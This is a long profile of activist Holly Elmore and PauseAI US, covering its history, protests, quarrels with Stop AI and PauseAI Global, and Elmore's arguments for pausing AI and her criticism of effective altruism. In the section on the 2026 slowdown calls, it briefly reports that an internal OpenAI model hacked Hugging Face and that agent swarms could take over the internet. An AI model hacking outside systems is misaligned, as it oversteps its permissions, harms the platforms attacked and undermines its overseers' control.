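# Holly Elmore's move from effective altruism research to leading PauseAI US

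## Who Holly Elmore is and how PauseAI US began

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, a nonprofit that campaigns for a pause in AI. She uses "pause" to mean a global and indefinite halt to developing more advanced AI until it is safe to proceed. Before 2023 she was an evolutionary biologist, a student organiser and then a researcher on wild animal welfare. She spent much of that earlier career in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, and to act on them. Effective altruists give to global health charities, campaign for farmed animals and, increasingly, work on risks from AI. They hold many of their debates on the EA Forum, a public site where readers vote posts up or down (the net score is called karma).

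### From Harvard to full-time campaigning

Elmore started a doctorate at Harvard in 2013 and helped organise the university's EA groups from 2014 to 2020. She described those years in a funding application that she posted in July 2023 on Manifund, a website where people pitch projects to donors. She counted a podcast and a career-advice fellowship among her successes, and an attempted partnership with Harvard's practical ethics centre among the projects that fizzled out. She thought her most important contribution was being available to advise people one at a time and do the paperwork that kept the groups alive when little else was going on. She also wrote that she had persuaded her committee to accept a "minimal dissertation" because she no longer felt sure about an academic career.

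She then joined Rethink Priorities, a think tank with close ties to effective altruism, to work on how people might reduce the suffering of wild animals. She had trained as a biologist, but she found that the productive questions were closer to sociology and journalism. She worked on how to implement the interventions that people would find most palatable. By the end, she did not believe that wild animal welfare was a promising cause.

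The AI safety community consists of the researchers, policy staff and funders who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, many of them linked to effective altruism. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter to the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The letter asked them to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The companies carried on, but the idea of a pause was now in the newspapers. In *Holly Elmore*, a short profile on the institute's website, Elmore wrote that after the letter she saw a role for herself that nobody was trying to fill. She went on to demand much more than the letter did, since her pause has no end date.

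By July 2023 Elmore had quit her job and was living on a gift from a donor, Greg Colbourn, that covered two months of expenses. She asked for $85,000 on Manifund to cover six months: $50,000 in salary (about a fifth of it for self-employment tax), $10,000 for travel, $10,000 for events and supplies, and a $15,000 buffer. She had no organisation yet, and wrote only that she might found one in that time. Her models were the environmental movement and the campaign against nuclear proliferation. She argued that environmentalism draws its political power from non-experts who grasp the main issues and vote on them, and that AI safety had nobody like that. She proposed to find such people through a web forum, articles in the press, demonstrations, local politics and what she called "stunts", such as suing AI companies for building weapons of mass destruction.

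Two terms from that application recur in the later quarrels. One is the Overton window, the range of proposals that people consider acceptable to discuss at a given time. Elmore wanted to shift it so that the companies would have to prove their products safe, whereas now their critics have to justify interfering. The other is the inside game, which means working within the institutions one wants to change, as opposed to the outside game of putting public pressure on them. Elmore offered to play the outside game while staying in touch with the people playing the inside one. She acknowledged that she lacked expertise in machine learning, and she named hardware overhang as the most serious technical objection to her plan. The worry is that computing power and better algorithms accumulate during a pause, so that capabilities jump when it ends.

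Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, had the same idea a little earlier and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to Goldman (2026), in the *Fortune* article *Pause AI and Stop AI*, the group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Elmore and Meindertsma were soon working together. The EA Forum's *PauseAI* topic page lists a post they wrote with Joseph Miller, now head of PauseAI UK, on an international PauseAI protest and activism under uncertainty.

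### A separate organisation

Accounts differ on whether PauseAI US began in 2023 or 2024. Elmore was campaigning in 2023, but PauseAI's *Legal information* page lists 24 January 2024 as the date the organisation registered as a nonprofit corporation in California, with Elmore as the contact. A newer version of the page dates the Dutch foundation behind PauseAI Global, the international body, to 13 February 2024, so PauseAI US did not begin as a branch of an existing Dutch charity. The two bodies shared a name and a demand, and PauseAI for a time listed the American group among national organisations that each run their own campaigns.

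Late in 2024 PauseAI US had a staff of three, with Elmore as executive director, Felix De Simone as organising director in Washington and Lee Green, whom Elmore had just hired, running operations. De Simone had organised an EA group at the University of Chicago and worked on state environmental campaigns. Salaries came to about $260,000 a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large funder of AI safety work, had made several smaller grants to the organisation but gave it nothing in its main round, which left it with money only until the end of December. One supporter then donated $90,000. A year later Elmore still had a staff of three, projected a budget of $440,000 and set out to raise $1 million in 2026, partly to build a reserve and hire. By comparison, PauseAI Global says it has spent under $600,000 in three years across more than 15 countries.

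Large institutions have mostly not funded PauseAI US. In the comments on *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election*, an appeal to EA Forum readers, the organisation wrote that it had no big funders and that Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), the largest funder linked to effective altruism, would not support it. By contrast, Goldman reports that PauseAI Global's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute.

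The money pays for protests, local groups and lobbying. Volunteers run the local groups, and PauseAI US asks them for five to ten unpaid hours a week in its advertisement *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders*. PauseAI US reports in its fundraising profile that it has more than 50 such groups in 25 states and has held 194 meetings with lawmakers and generated over 5,000 calls and emails to their offices. These figures are self-reported, and the count of calls is rough because for a time callers had to log them in an online form. Still, the growth looks real enough, since De Simone had talked to 16 congressional offices in his first few months in Washington in 2024. The leadership does not expect to win a treaty soon and thinks most of its effect will come from making milder safety laws look reasonable.

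### On the streets and in Congress in 2026

In March 2026 nearly 200 people marched through San Francisco under the banner "Stop the AI Race", from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI. Dada (2026) reports in *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* that they included members of PauseAI, academics, former employees of AI companies and members of QuitGPT, a group that asks people to give up AI tools. The marchers wanted each company to commit to pausing if all the other leading companies did too. This demand is softer than Elmore's because it leaves the decision with the companies.

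PauseAI US's larger effort that spring was PauseCon, a conference it held in Washington in April. *Fortune*'s reporter spoke to Elmore during it. The fullest description is *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, by an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, who attended in a personal capacity. Volunteers came from as far away as Boise and Anchorage. They made signs, attended a lobbying workshop, rallied in front of the Capitol on the Monday and met congressional staff. De Simone arranged meetings for at least sixty people.

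At the workshop, the organisers told them to ask each office to support a global treaty halting the most advanced AI development and to speak publicly about the risk of extinction. As a more moderate option, they could ask offices to support the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat. The organisers also said that PauseAI US does not work with AI companies because they think people inside the companies are too open to capture, the process by which people who depend on an industry for pay, access or status come to share its views.

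The participant came away more or less persuaded, so their critical observations carry some weight. The rally drew little outside attention, and the effect of the meetings was hard to judge because congressional staffers are expected to be polite to visitors. At the time, the leadership hoped to grow from about 30 local groups to about 75 within the year. If those figures are right, the 50 or so groups in the organisation's profile represent a little under half of the planned growth.

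PauseAI US is no longer the only group organising American protests against AI development. On 20 October 2026, the nonprofit Irreplaceable held rallies in 50 American cities and on college campuses to call for a freeze on AI development. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders had launched the group in August. Only about two dozen people came to the rally outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

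### The ban on breaking the law, and Stop AI

PauseAI US requires its volunteers to be nonviolent and to obey the law, which rules out even peaceful civil disobedience such as blocking a doorway and waiting for the police. The requirement to obey the law has already split the movement once, when Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, two activists involved in PauseAI, wanted to break the law in protest. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. The two men founded Stop AI in 2024.

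The new group did what Elmore had forbidden. *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, published by the AI newsletter Transformer in November 2025, reports that police arrested three of the group's protesters, including Reichstadter, in February 2025 for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. That same month, a Stop AI protester jumped on stage at an EA conference and called the speaker, who chairs the trust that oversees Anthropic, a murderer. The similar names have caused problems for Elmore ever since. At least one effective altruist publicly blamed PauseAI for a Stop AI disruption before correcting the mistake.

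In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned the police that Kirchner was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting one of Stop AI's leaders in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence, and he was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says that it removed both founders in 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence. PauseAI US responded that it had not worked with Stop AI since that group began. This is compatible with Transformer's report that PauseAI organised a protest with Kirchner in 2024. Elmore ended that working relationship with the expulsion, well before anyone spoke of violence.

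### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, while Elmore was travelling to Washington for the demonstration, someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect, a 20-year-old man, also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn it down. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

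He had, however, used both groups' online forums. Goldman reports that he joined PauseAI's Discord server, a chat site open to anyone, about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there. PauseAI said that none contained an explicit call to violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that midnight was close and that it was "time to actually act". According to Stop AI, he asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, was told firmly that it would, and stopped posting. Elmore pointed out that the Discord server belongs to the global network, that PauseAI US organises in separate channels, and that he never held an official role. He averaged fewer than two messages a month, which suggests that he was on the fringe of the group, though it cannot show what he took from reading other people's messages.

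Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told *Fortune* that Elmore never advocates violence but keeps "raising the stakes about doom". She cited a 2024 documentary in which Elmore holds a sign about humanity not surviving smarter-than-human AI. Weiss-Blatt argues that young and anxious followers who are repeatedly told that extinction is imminent can turn to extreme action without anyone telling them to. In the same article, Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, cautioned against lumping together groups that want to destroy technology by force and those that want regulation or a pause. He thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and warned that ignoring their concerns breeds resentment that can end in violence, as it did with the Luddites.

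Weiss-Blatt is talking about the effect of frightening language on a few vulnerable listeners, which could be real even if every organiser is peaceful. Lubrano is talking about what the organisations are and how to treat them, so the two don't quite contradict each other. Neither offered evidence on how this suspect came to his views.

### The break with PauseAI Global

Few outsiders knew that PauseAI and PauseAI US were separate organisations. In *Best way to start a local group*, a volunteer who had already worked for PauseAI describes applying to start a chapter and realising only afterwards that the application had gone to PauseAI US.

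By early September 2026, PauseAI Global's chief executive had emailed supporters that PauseAI "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership", a line that readers quote under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. PauseAI Global objected to attacks on people's character, not to any lawbreaking. It considers such attacks incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence and useless for winning over the people it wants in the discussion. It had promised in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* to be respectful and act in good faith. Several readers who dislike Elmore's manner still found it odd to treat criticism of someone's character as a breach of nonviolence. The email could lose Elmore allies and donations, but it could not remove her because PauseAI US is a separate corporation.

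## Why Elmore gave up research to campaign for a pause

In an early 2024 interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, Elmore said that she had learned the arguments about catastrophic AI through effective altruism. She had known them for about ten years when she started working on the problem in April 2023, after the Future of Life Institute's open letter. She was moved to act by evidence that ordinary people would listen. AI safety researchers had long told each other that the public could not follow the issue and that politicians would think them crazy for raising it. Then polls showed that most Americans would support a pause, and Elmore assumed that the community would take its case to the public. She had already lost faith in wild animal welfare as a cause, so she was free to help.

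Elmore looked for a campaign to volunteer for and found nobody in the San Francisco Bay Area willing to run one. She described the search to Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, in an October 2023 conversation titled *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. People she had trusted to have the situation under control mocked the idea of political campaigning or pulled rank to avoid discussing it. They reminded her of the adults who had defended eating meat to her when she was a child and never needed a good argument because society already agreed with them.

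It also puzzled her that people who thought the world might end were not out protesting. She later described a "missing mood" among experts in Berkeley. The phrase refers to the absence of a feeling that someone's stated beliefs ought to produce, which in this case would be alarm. As evidence of what those experts really believed, this is weak. Miles took the danger seriously and still said he was just not a person who goes to protests. (He had been to one of Elmore's, outside Meta's San Francisco office, with a sign that read "Careful Now".)

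### What the polls measured

Elmore made her full case in September 2023, in an essay for a week-long EA Forum debate about pausing AI. The essay relied heavily on polling. In the week after the open letter, the polling firm YouGov found that between 58% and 61% of American adults supported a pause on AI research, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities, Elmore's former employer, repeated the poll and got 51%. In a survey in late August, 58% favoured a six-month pause. In another that month, 82% said technology executives could not be trusted to regulate themselves.

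These figures show that a pause was a respectable opinion in 2023, which many people in AI safety had not realized. They do not show majority support for Elmore's goal of a worldwide halt with no end date, which goes much further than a six-month break. The gap between 51% and 61% also suggests that many people had no settled view.

Recent support is harder to measure. EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy* reports that 64% of Americans support a pause until AI is proven safe, but it gives no date or pollster, so the figure cannot establish a trend. The 2026 midterm campaign is better evidence of public opinion. Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from investors and from OpenAI's Greg Brockman, set out in 2025 to discourage AI regulation. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), by October 2026 the fund had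 reported a quarter with no new donations. Hashim and Irwin also describe voters as wanting AI regulation and report that funds backing AI safety had become a major force in the election. But many people who want regulation would not vote for a pause.

### The argument from animal welfare

The 2023 essay centres on a comparison with campaigns for farmed animals. The Humane League, a charity popular with effective altruists, persuades food companies to adopt better welfare standards, such as larger cages. Several people told Elmore they would rather build "a Humane League for AI" than hold protests. She pointed out that the Humane League holds protests too. More importantly, it works alongside groups such as Direct Action Everywhere, whose members break into farms at night, take animals away and film the conditions. A company that refuses to deal with the Humane League may then face these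 more radical groups. The association doesn't seem to harm moderate groups. The Good Food Institute could praise the meat producer Tyson Foods for investing in a clean-meat startup while the Humane League was attacking Tyson on social media.

Elmore argued that AI safety had built only the moderate half of this system. She thought this had made sense while the public regarded AI risk as science fiction, because only research and quiet influence had a chance of working. By 2023 the public no longer saw it that way, but nobody was playing the outside game.

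She expected outside pressure to help the insiders directly. People had told her they were afraid to annoy the AI companies in case the companies stopped cooperating with the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that was testing their models for dangerous abilities. If the public were angry enough, she wrote, the companies might beg for such tests to clear their names. Even dull regulation would cause delay, which is normally a drawback but was what Elmore wanted. American law, for example, requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of large projects, and an assessment takes 3.4 years on average.

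The comparison explains well why a movement might need both kinds of group. It is less convincing as a forecast, because a company can give its hens more room and keep selling eggs, whereas Elmore asks AI companies to stop developing what they exist to develop. Her historical examples, which include the abolition of slavery and votes for women, are also all successful campaigns, and she admitted that it is difficult to prove what caused such social changes. Miles suspected that inventors do more than campaigners, and suggested that reliable birth control may have done more for women than activism did. Elmore largely agreed about history in general, but answered that AI was a special case because campaigners were trying to gain time before a particular technology arrived.

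### Why the slogan is "pause"

A pause would put the burden of proof on the AI companies, which Elmore had wanted since her funding application. She also thought "pause" was the safest slogan. Campaigners have little control over how a slogan turns into policy, so she wanted one that would do no harm if people misunderstood it. "Align AI" could do harm. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, and a politician who half understood it might fund more powerful systems in the name of safety. "Regulate AI" could mean almost anything. Even a clumsy version of a pause would slow AI development.

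This argument is persuasive if slowing down is nearly always good, but Miles wasn't sure it was. He worried that people would take "Pause AI" to include narrow, useful systems that could save lives. Elmore replied that she did mean to pause deployment as well as development, though she qualified this with "I think". Her essay had asked only for a halt to developing the most advanced models. Misreadings of the slogan may be harmless, but they were evidently easier to make than she had claimed.

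### Hardware overhang

The technical objection to a pause that Elmore takes most seriously is hardware overhang. A model's power depends on how much computing goes into training it and how efficiently the algorithms use that computing. If a treaty stopped large training runs for three years while the supply of chips and the efficiency of algorithms both doubled every year, the first unrestricted run afterwards could use eight times the hardware with algorithms eight times as efficient, a 64-fold jump in effective computing power. Without the treaty, developers would have built and studied the models in between. In the worst case, the jump caused by the pause would produce the first model that nobody can control.

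In response, the essay proposed letting the permitted amount of computing rise on a controlled schedule, an idea Elmore took from the researcher Jaime Sevilla. In The Inside View she also questioned whether chips would pile up. AI data centres are by far the main customers for these chips, so manufacturers would make fewer during a pause, and she expected algorithms to improve more slowly too. This reply suits her own proposal better than the six-month version in the polls, because few manufacturers would shut down a production line for half a year. Elmore accepted that it also makes the pause harder to enforce, since inspectors would need to monitor research on algorithms as well as warehouses full of chips.

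Another worry is that a halt with no end date might never end. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, pointed to moratoria that began as temporary and became permanent. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) compares this worry to that of a person on fire who objects to being put out in case they can never get warm again. She thinks people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology. She was still having this argument in November 2026.

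### Politics, access and vague demands

Elmore worried most that the issue would become politicised. She imagined Donald Trump announcing that he wanted to "Pause AI" and half the country turning against the idea overnight. To prevent this, she wanted a coalition too broad to be identified with one party. At least on paper, such a coalition now backs *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and Pause AI. In September 2026, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers of AI, as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports. The scenario Elmore imagined has not happened, but a president's hostility could divide voters as much as his support would.

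Others feared that rude campaigners would make insiders lose their access to companies and officials. Elmore replied that, in her experience of animal advocacy, radical vegans made the reasonable ones more welcome. She also doubted that access was much use to evaluators who had to avoid giving offence.

Elmore answered the complaint that "pause" is too vague to be a policy by saying that legislators write the details of a law, while campaigners show them that the public supports its purpose. This fairly describes how protest movements work, but somebody still has to decide how to verify a worldwide halt. The employees who petitioned the American government in July 2026 asked it to work on this problem because the tools to verify a halt did not exist.

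### Accuracy on a protest sign

Miles had a different objection, which was that campaigning affects how campaigners think. He compared careful reasoning to making semiconductors, where workers filter the air and never touch anything with their hands, and political argument to mud wrestling. He doubted anyone could do both. He argued that people choose a phrase because it persuades, forget why they chose it, and end up believing it. He also said it felt almost dishonest to yell for a policy when he thought there was at least a 20% chance it would make things worse.

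Elmore thought people could switch between the two ways of talking. A sign has room for only a few words, and a statement can leave out detail without being false. She was not very worried if people came away with a picture of AI skewed towards danger, because she most needed to tell them about the danger.

A few months later, a mistake by Elmore gave Miles's worry some support. OpenAI had loosened its usage policy on military work, and she made this a theme of a protest at its offices in February 2024. Her press release said instead that the company had changed its charter, the document that sets out its founding principles, which would have been much more serious. She corrected the mistake when she noticed it and told the protesters, but wrote that hearing herself repeat the wrong word had half convinced her it was true. The mistake was accidental rather than deliberate spin, but what followed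 was very close to the process Miles had described.

Miles ended the conversation convinced that pausing would be better than not pausing, but still unsure whether campaigning for a pause would improve the world. But he had moved towards thinking that people who pride themselves on rationality were being irrational in refusing to consider it.

### Whether to wait

Carl Shulman, a researcher whose opinions on AI are influential among effective altruists, did not sign the 2023 letter. He argued that a pause would achieve much more later, when the stakes were higher and the evidence of danger clearer, and that an early voluntary pause might prevent a later one. He thought the political effort would do more good if it went into alignment research and helping governments supervise AI companies. He said he might feel differently about a binding agreement among the great powers.

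That last condition matters because Elmore is asking for a binding global agreement. She said Shulman had written to her to clarify that he objected to unilateral pauses. The case against those is fairly strong. A report on pause mechanisms, which Fudan University summarises, argues that a company that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors without making the world much safer. It proposes that the leading developers in several countries stop together, with verification.

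Elmore rejected the rest of the argument outright. She argued that governments take years to act, so anyone who wants a pause at any date has to start asking for it now. In her view, nobody knows when AI development will become too dangerous, and anyone who did would already have solved much of the problem. She dismissed the idea that society gets only one chance at a pause, because she expected the proposal to become more popular as people got used to it. She also thought a pause at the last possible moment would be precarious, because a single violation could produce superintelligence.

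Elmore's argument is a good reason to start campaigning for a pause early, but it does not settle when the pause itself should begin. One EA Forum reader suggested to her that people could campaign now for a halt that takes effect when AI crosses some agreed threshold.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In July 2026 an internal OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About a week later, 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Notebookcheck, the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI organised it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed it. The petition asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI down, but it did not ask anyone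 to slow down yet.

Amodei did so on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, quickly agreed. In November, Amodei followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps by Anthropic.

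None of this is a pause in Elmore's sense, and Amodei expects that progress "will still seem fast". But the heads of three rival companies were now publicly agreeing that AI was moving too quickly, and a campaigner might reasonably want some credit for that.

The sequence of events does little to support her case. The calls came after security failures and a jump in capabilities, which the people involved gave as their reasons. The petition is about AI systems that automate AI research. In the statements collected in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, signatories talk about the speed of progress and the pressure of competition, and none mentions protesters. But people do not always know or admit what influenced them, and three years of campaigning may have made it easier for an employee to sign.

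The petition's wording could have two opposite explanations. thezvi praised its organisers for talking about "pacing" and avoiding words like "pause" and "shutdown", which let more people sign. Elmore's demand for a pause may have made pacing look moderate, as her theory predicts. Or "pause" may have become so unpopular inside the companies that the organisers had to avoid it. One OpenAI signatory promised to fight to ensure that "we don't pause forever", while another, Micah Carroll, wanted the option of an indefinite ban.

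In January, Amodei (2026) criticized the early campaigning in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that their calls for extreme action had made a backlash inevitable. Any such backlash did not stop him from calling for a slowdown eight months later.

The year also tested Elmore's views on "warning shots", meaning accidents serious enough to alarm people without destroying them. In 2024 many people in AI safety told her to wait for one. She replied that there might never be one, and that a movement needs organisers in place before an opportunity arises. She was too pessimistic on the first point. State lawmakers used that phrase in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which the New York State Assembly published. Her second point is stronger, because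 the petition did need organisers, although they came from other groups.

### The essay's predictions

The 2023 essay predicted what would happen if people working on AI safety kept to research and quiet influence. Elmore and others then began campaigning, so the predictions were never properly tested, but they are still worth comparing with what had happened by December 2026.

Elmore predicted that the AI companies would control the public narrative about AI, and they do control much of it. The most prominent call for a slowdown came from the head of a company that was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026) objected to this in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. But lawmakers, unions and churches were also being heard, and the fund that tried to elect a Congress friendlier to the companies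 was running short of donors.

She also warned that it might be too late to start a pause once the issue had become political or the companies had become involved in their own regulation. Amodei is now proposing principles for laws that would bind his company, which is at least a step towards such involvement. The political risk looks less serious so far, since the demand for a slowdown had more powerful supporters in late 2026 than in 2023.

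Her last prediction was that society would become entangled with AI and grow to like it, so that people would resist a pause even when the danger was clearer. Society has become entangled with AI, but more through money than affection. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI build-out as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and reports that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on it. Many Americans who would vote to slow AI down have savings that partly depend on its growth.

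## Elmore's charge that effective altruism and AI safety serve the AI companies

In 2016 Elmore thought effective altruists should try to get safety-minded people into OpenAI. The company was small and supposed to put safety first, so early hires might shape its culture. By her 2023 essay she was less hopeful. She still thought insiders' relationships with the AI companies were worth maintaining, but she also thought those relationships made people timid. In April 2025 she told everyone working for an AI company to quit, and by the end of that year she no longer considered herself an effective altruist.

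### Why she thinks insiders cannot change the companies

Elmore made her case on the EA Forum in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025). She wrote that joining a company to influence it stopped making sense around the release of ChatGPT, because the companies now had a method that worked, a very valuable product and competitors to beat. In her view, one effective altruist who joins a firm of a thousand people, with investors to satisfy, has almost no chance of changing its course and a good chance of being changed by it.

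Her main example was OpenAI, which had effective altruists on its board and in its safety teams. She said Altman talked fluently about safety for years, then discarded the effective altruists when he no longer needed them. She thought Anthropic was going the same way. It did safety research and had earlier promised not to advance the frontier, but it still trained bigger models.

She thought the worst damage was that effective altruists, including many who never worked for an AI company, kept quiet about the danger. Some have signed agreements that restrict what they can say. Others hope for a job at an AI company, need the cooperation of people who work at one, or trust friends who do. If a respected researcher says nothing against Anthropic because they hope to join it next year, friends who defer to that researcher will conclude that Anthropic must be fine, although nobody has lied to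 them or taken a bribe.

In comments on the forum, Elmore added that effective altruists reason so flexibly that they can always find themselves an exception. She also accused the average effective altruist of complicity in "safetywashing", which means using safety work to make a dangerous business look responsible.

Jason, a forum reader, made the related point that almost everyone believes they influence other people more than other people influence them, but this cannot be true of everyone. A company that provides a new employee's salary, colleagues and social life probably influences the employee more than the employee influences the company.

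The argument is persuasive partly because it does not require anyone to be wicked. But it is hard to refute, because Elmore can treat silence as a sign of capture and a reasoned defence of the companies as rationalisation. The best evidence therefore comes from people who depend on the companies and had to decide whether to criticise them.

### From a "courage problem" to "bye bye"

On 13 June 2025 Elmore wrote in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a thread she had started in 2022, that effective altruism had "a serious courage problem". She said she could accept people having a different theory of how to bring about change, but she was disappointed by the fear she saw when they considered opposing the AI companies, and by their reluctance to describe the danger in words the public could understand. She wrote that many of them cared more about belonging to a tech elite than about what happened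 to the world.

In the discussion that followed, she clarified that she mostly meant influential people in the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington, not effective altruists in other countries. She was less careful about this distinction later. In late 2025 she told the forum that she no longer considered herself "one of you". She predicted that the movement, if it survived, would split into supporters and opponents of the AI industry. She had also stopped believing that she could persuade effective altruists by argument, and expected them to change their minds once a pause became popular.

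On 24 December 2025 she posted *EAs would mostly not have been abolitionists*, an imaginary forum exchange set in 1858. Someone whose uncle owns slaves complains that the abolitionist movement has no jobs running plantations, which is what they trained for. The joke about careers in AI safety is sharp, but the comparison only works for readers who already think building AI is plainly wrong, and many of her readers did not. In *You can just leave EA*, she told people who felt her description did not fit them that they were free to stop calling themselves effective altruists.

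Elmore then wrote *Influence from within on AI doesn't work, so bye bye*, in which she called herself hypocritical for telling people they could not change AI companies from within while she was trying to change effective altruism from within. She said she would stop using her forum account. Effective altruists could still work with PauseAI on its terms, but she would not attend parties where she had to be nice to people who were "betraying humanity". AI company employees could still contact her to "spill dirt" or get help leaving.

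By July 2026 Elmore had moved from San Francisco to Washington. PauseAI US now puts less effort into protests outside company offices and more into getting voters to talk to their representatives. This takes her away from the AI companies, but people in Washington also have jobs and access to protect. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who debated her under the April post, thought the pressure to keep quiet about AI danger was stronger on people who wanted policy jobs than on those who dealt with the companies.

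### The accusation against Open Philanthropy

Elmore approached Open Philanthropy in 2023 about exploring a pause. She says that its staff gave her "nonsensical reasons" for refusing, and that they lied to her because they serve Anthropic's interests. Her evidence for that motive is circumstantial.

She listed that evidence in a long interview with Liron Shapira, a PauseAI US member who hosts the programme Doom Debates, published around 1 July 2026 as *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She pointed out that Open Philanthropy's first chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune Open Philanthropy gives away, invested in Anthropic at the start. Open Philanthropy also pays for programmes that train technical safety researchers, most of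 whom, she said, end up in the industry. She said she had learned that its staff privately called Anthropic "our player", but she did not say who told her.

With ties like these, Open Philanthropy should expect suspicion when it turns down a critic of the industry, but the ties do not show why it turned down Elmore. She does not repeat the supposedly nonsensical reasons in either account, so nobody else can judge them. In June 2025 she had also given a more ordinary explanation for her rejected grant applications, saying that the people deciding did not like protests.

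An Open Philanthropy employee, writing in a personal capacity, acknowledged that the organisation had not published much of its thinking on this kind of work, which has not helped its case. Open Philanthropy may have doubted an applicant who had no organisation yet, it may have agreed with Shulman that an early pause was a poor use of political capital, or Elmore's charge may be right.

### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

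Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019 and led the team that investigated how dangerous advanced AI might be. On 3 November 2025, he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he would help write the document describing the character and values of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He was quite uncertain, but thought this might be the most useful thing he could do to make AI safer.

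Carlsmith conceded much to people like Elmore. He gave a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's entire future. He wrote that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence and that the benefits of advanced AI did not currently justify the risk. He supported worldwide restraint until people understood how to build superintelligence safely, and he thought Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race on its own.

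Elmore replied "Sellout" on Twitter and called the post "grade A cope". In the interview with Shapira, she said that Carlsmith had listed every reason not to take the job and then taken it, and that she could not stand seeing people congratulate him. She thought he really joined because Anthropic was the most exciting place to be. She also thought that hiring such a well-liked effective altruist reassured other employees that they had done the right thing.

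Elmore has a point that admitting to a danger is easy if it never changes what anyone does. But Carlsmith listed reasons against the job and also believed that the work could reduce the danger, and calling him a sellout does not show that he was wrong. Shapira raised a more useful objection in the same interview when they discussed Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads the work on Claude's character. He argued that the personality of today's models is a poor guide to how a far more powerful system would behave. If so, Carlsmith may be wasting his time even if he joined for honest reasons.

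The discussion under Carlsmith's post supports Elmore's charge better than her own tweet did. A reader asked why Carlsmith would accept shares in Anthropic, since he could lose a fortune if he judged further training unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. He planned to take the shares anyway, at least for now, because he could donate the money and because he valued security and freedom for himself and his family. He promised to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave.

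An Anthropic employee wrote in the same discussion that shares had very little effect on their own judgement. They thought they were biased in plenty of other ways, by their social circle, their stable, high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know. This is almost exactly Elmore's theory. Another employee explained that Anthropic matches early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their shares. Charities that expect some of this money therefore have a stake in Anthropic's success, even if none of their staff own shares.

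### Whether to name people

Carlsmith's case began what Elmore calls her "call-out phase". She argues that criticizing the industry in general lets everyone in it feel that the criticism is about somebody else. If she politely asks a company employee whether they have considered the risks, they say they have been thinking about them for ten years. She would rather hurt people's feelings and make them look at their motives.

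*A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AI industry*, a forum post by another critic, makes a similar case. It argues that moral judgements apply to particular people, and that campaigners who avoid such judgements seem not to believe their own warnings.

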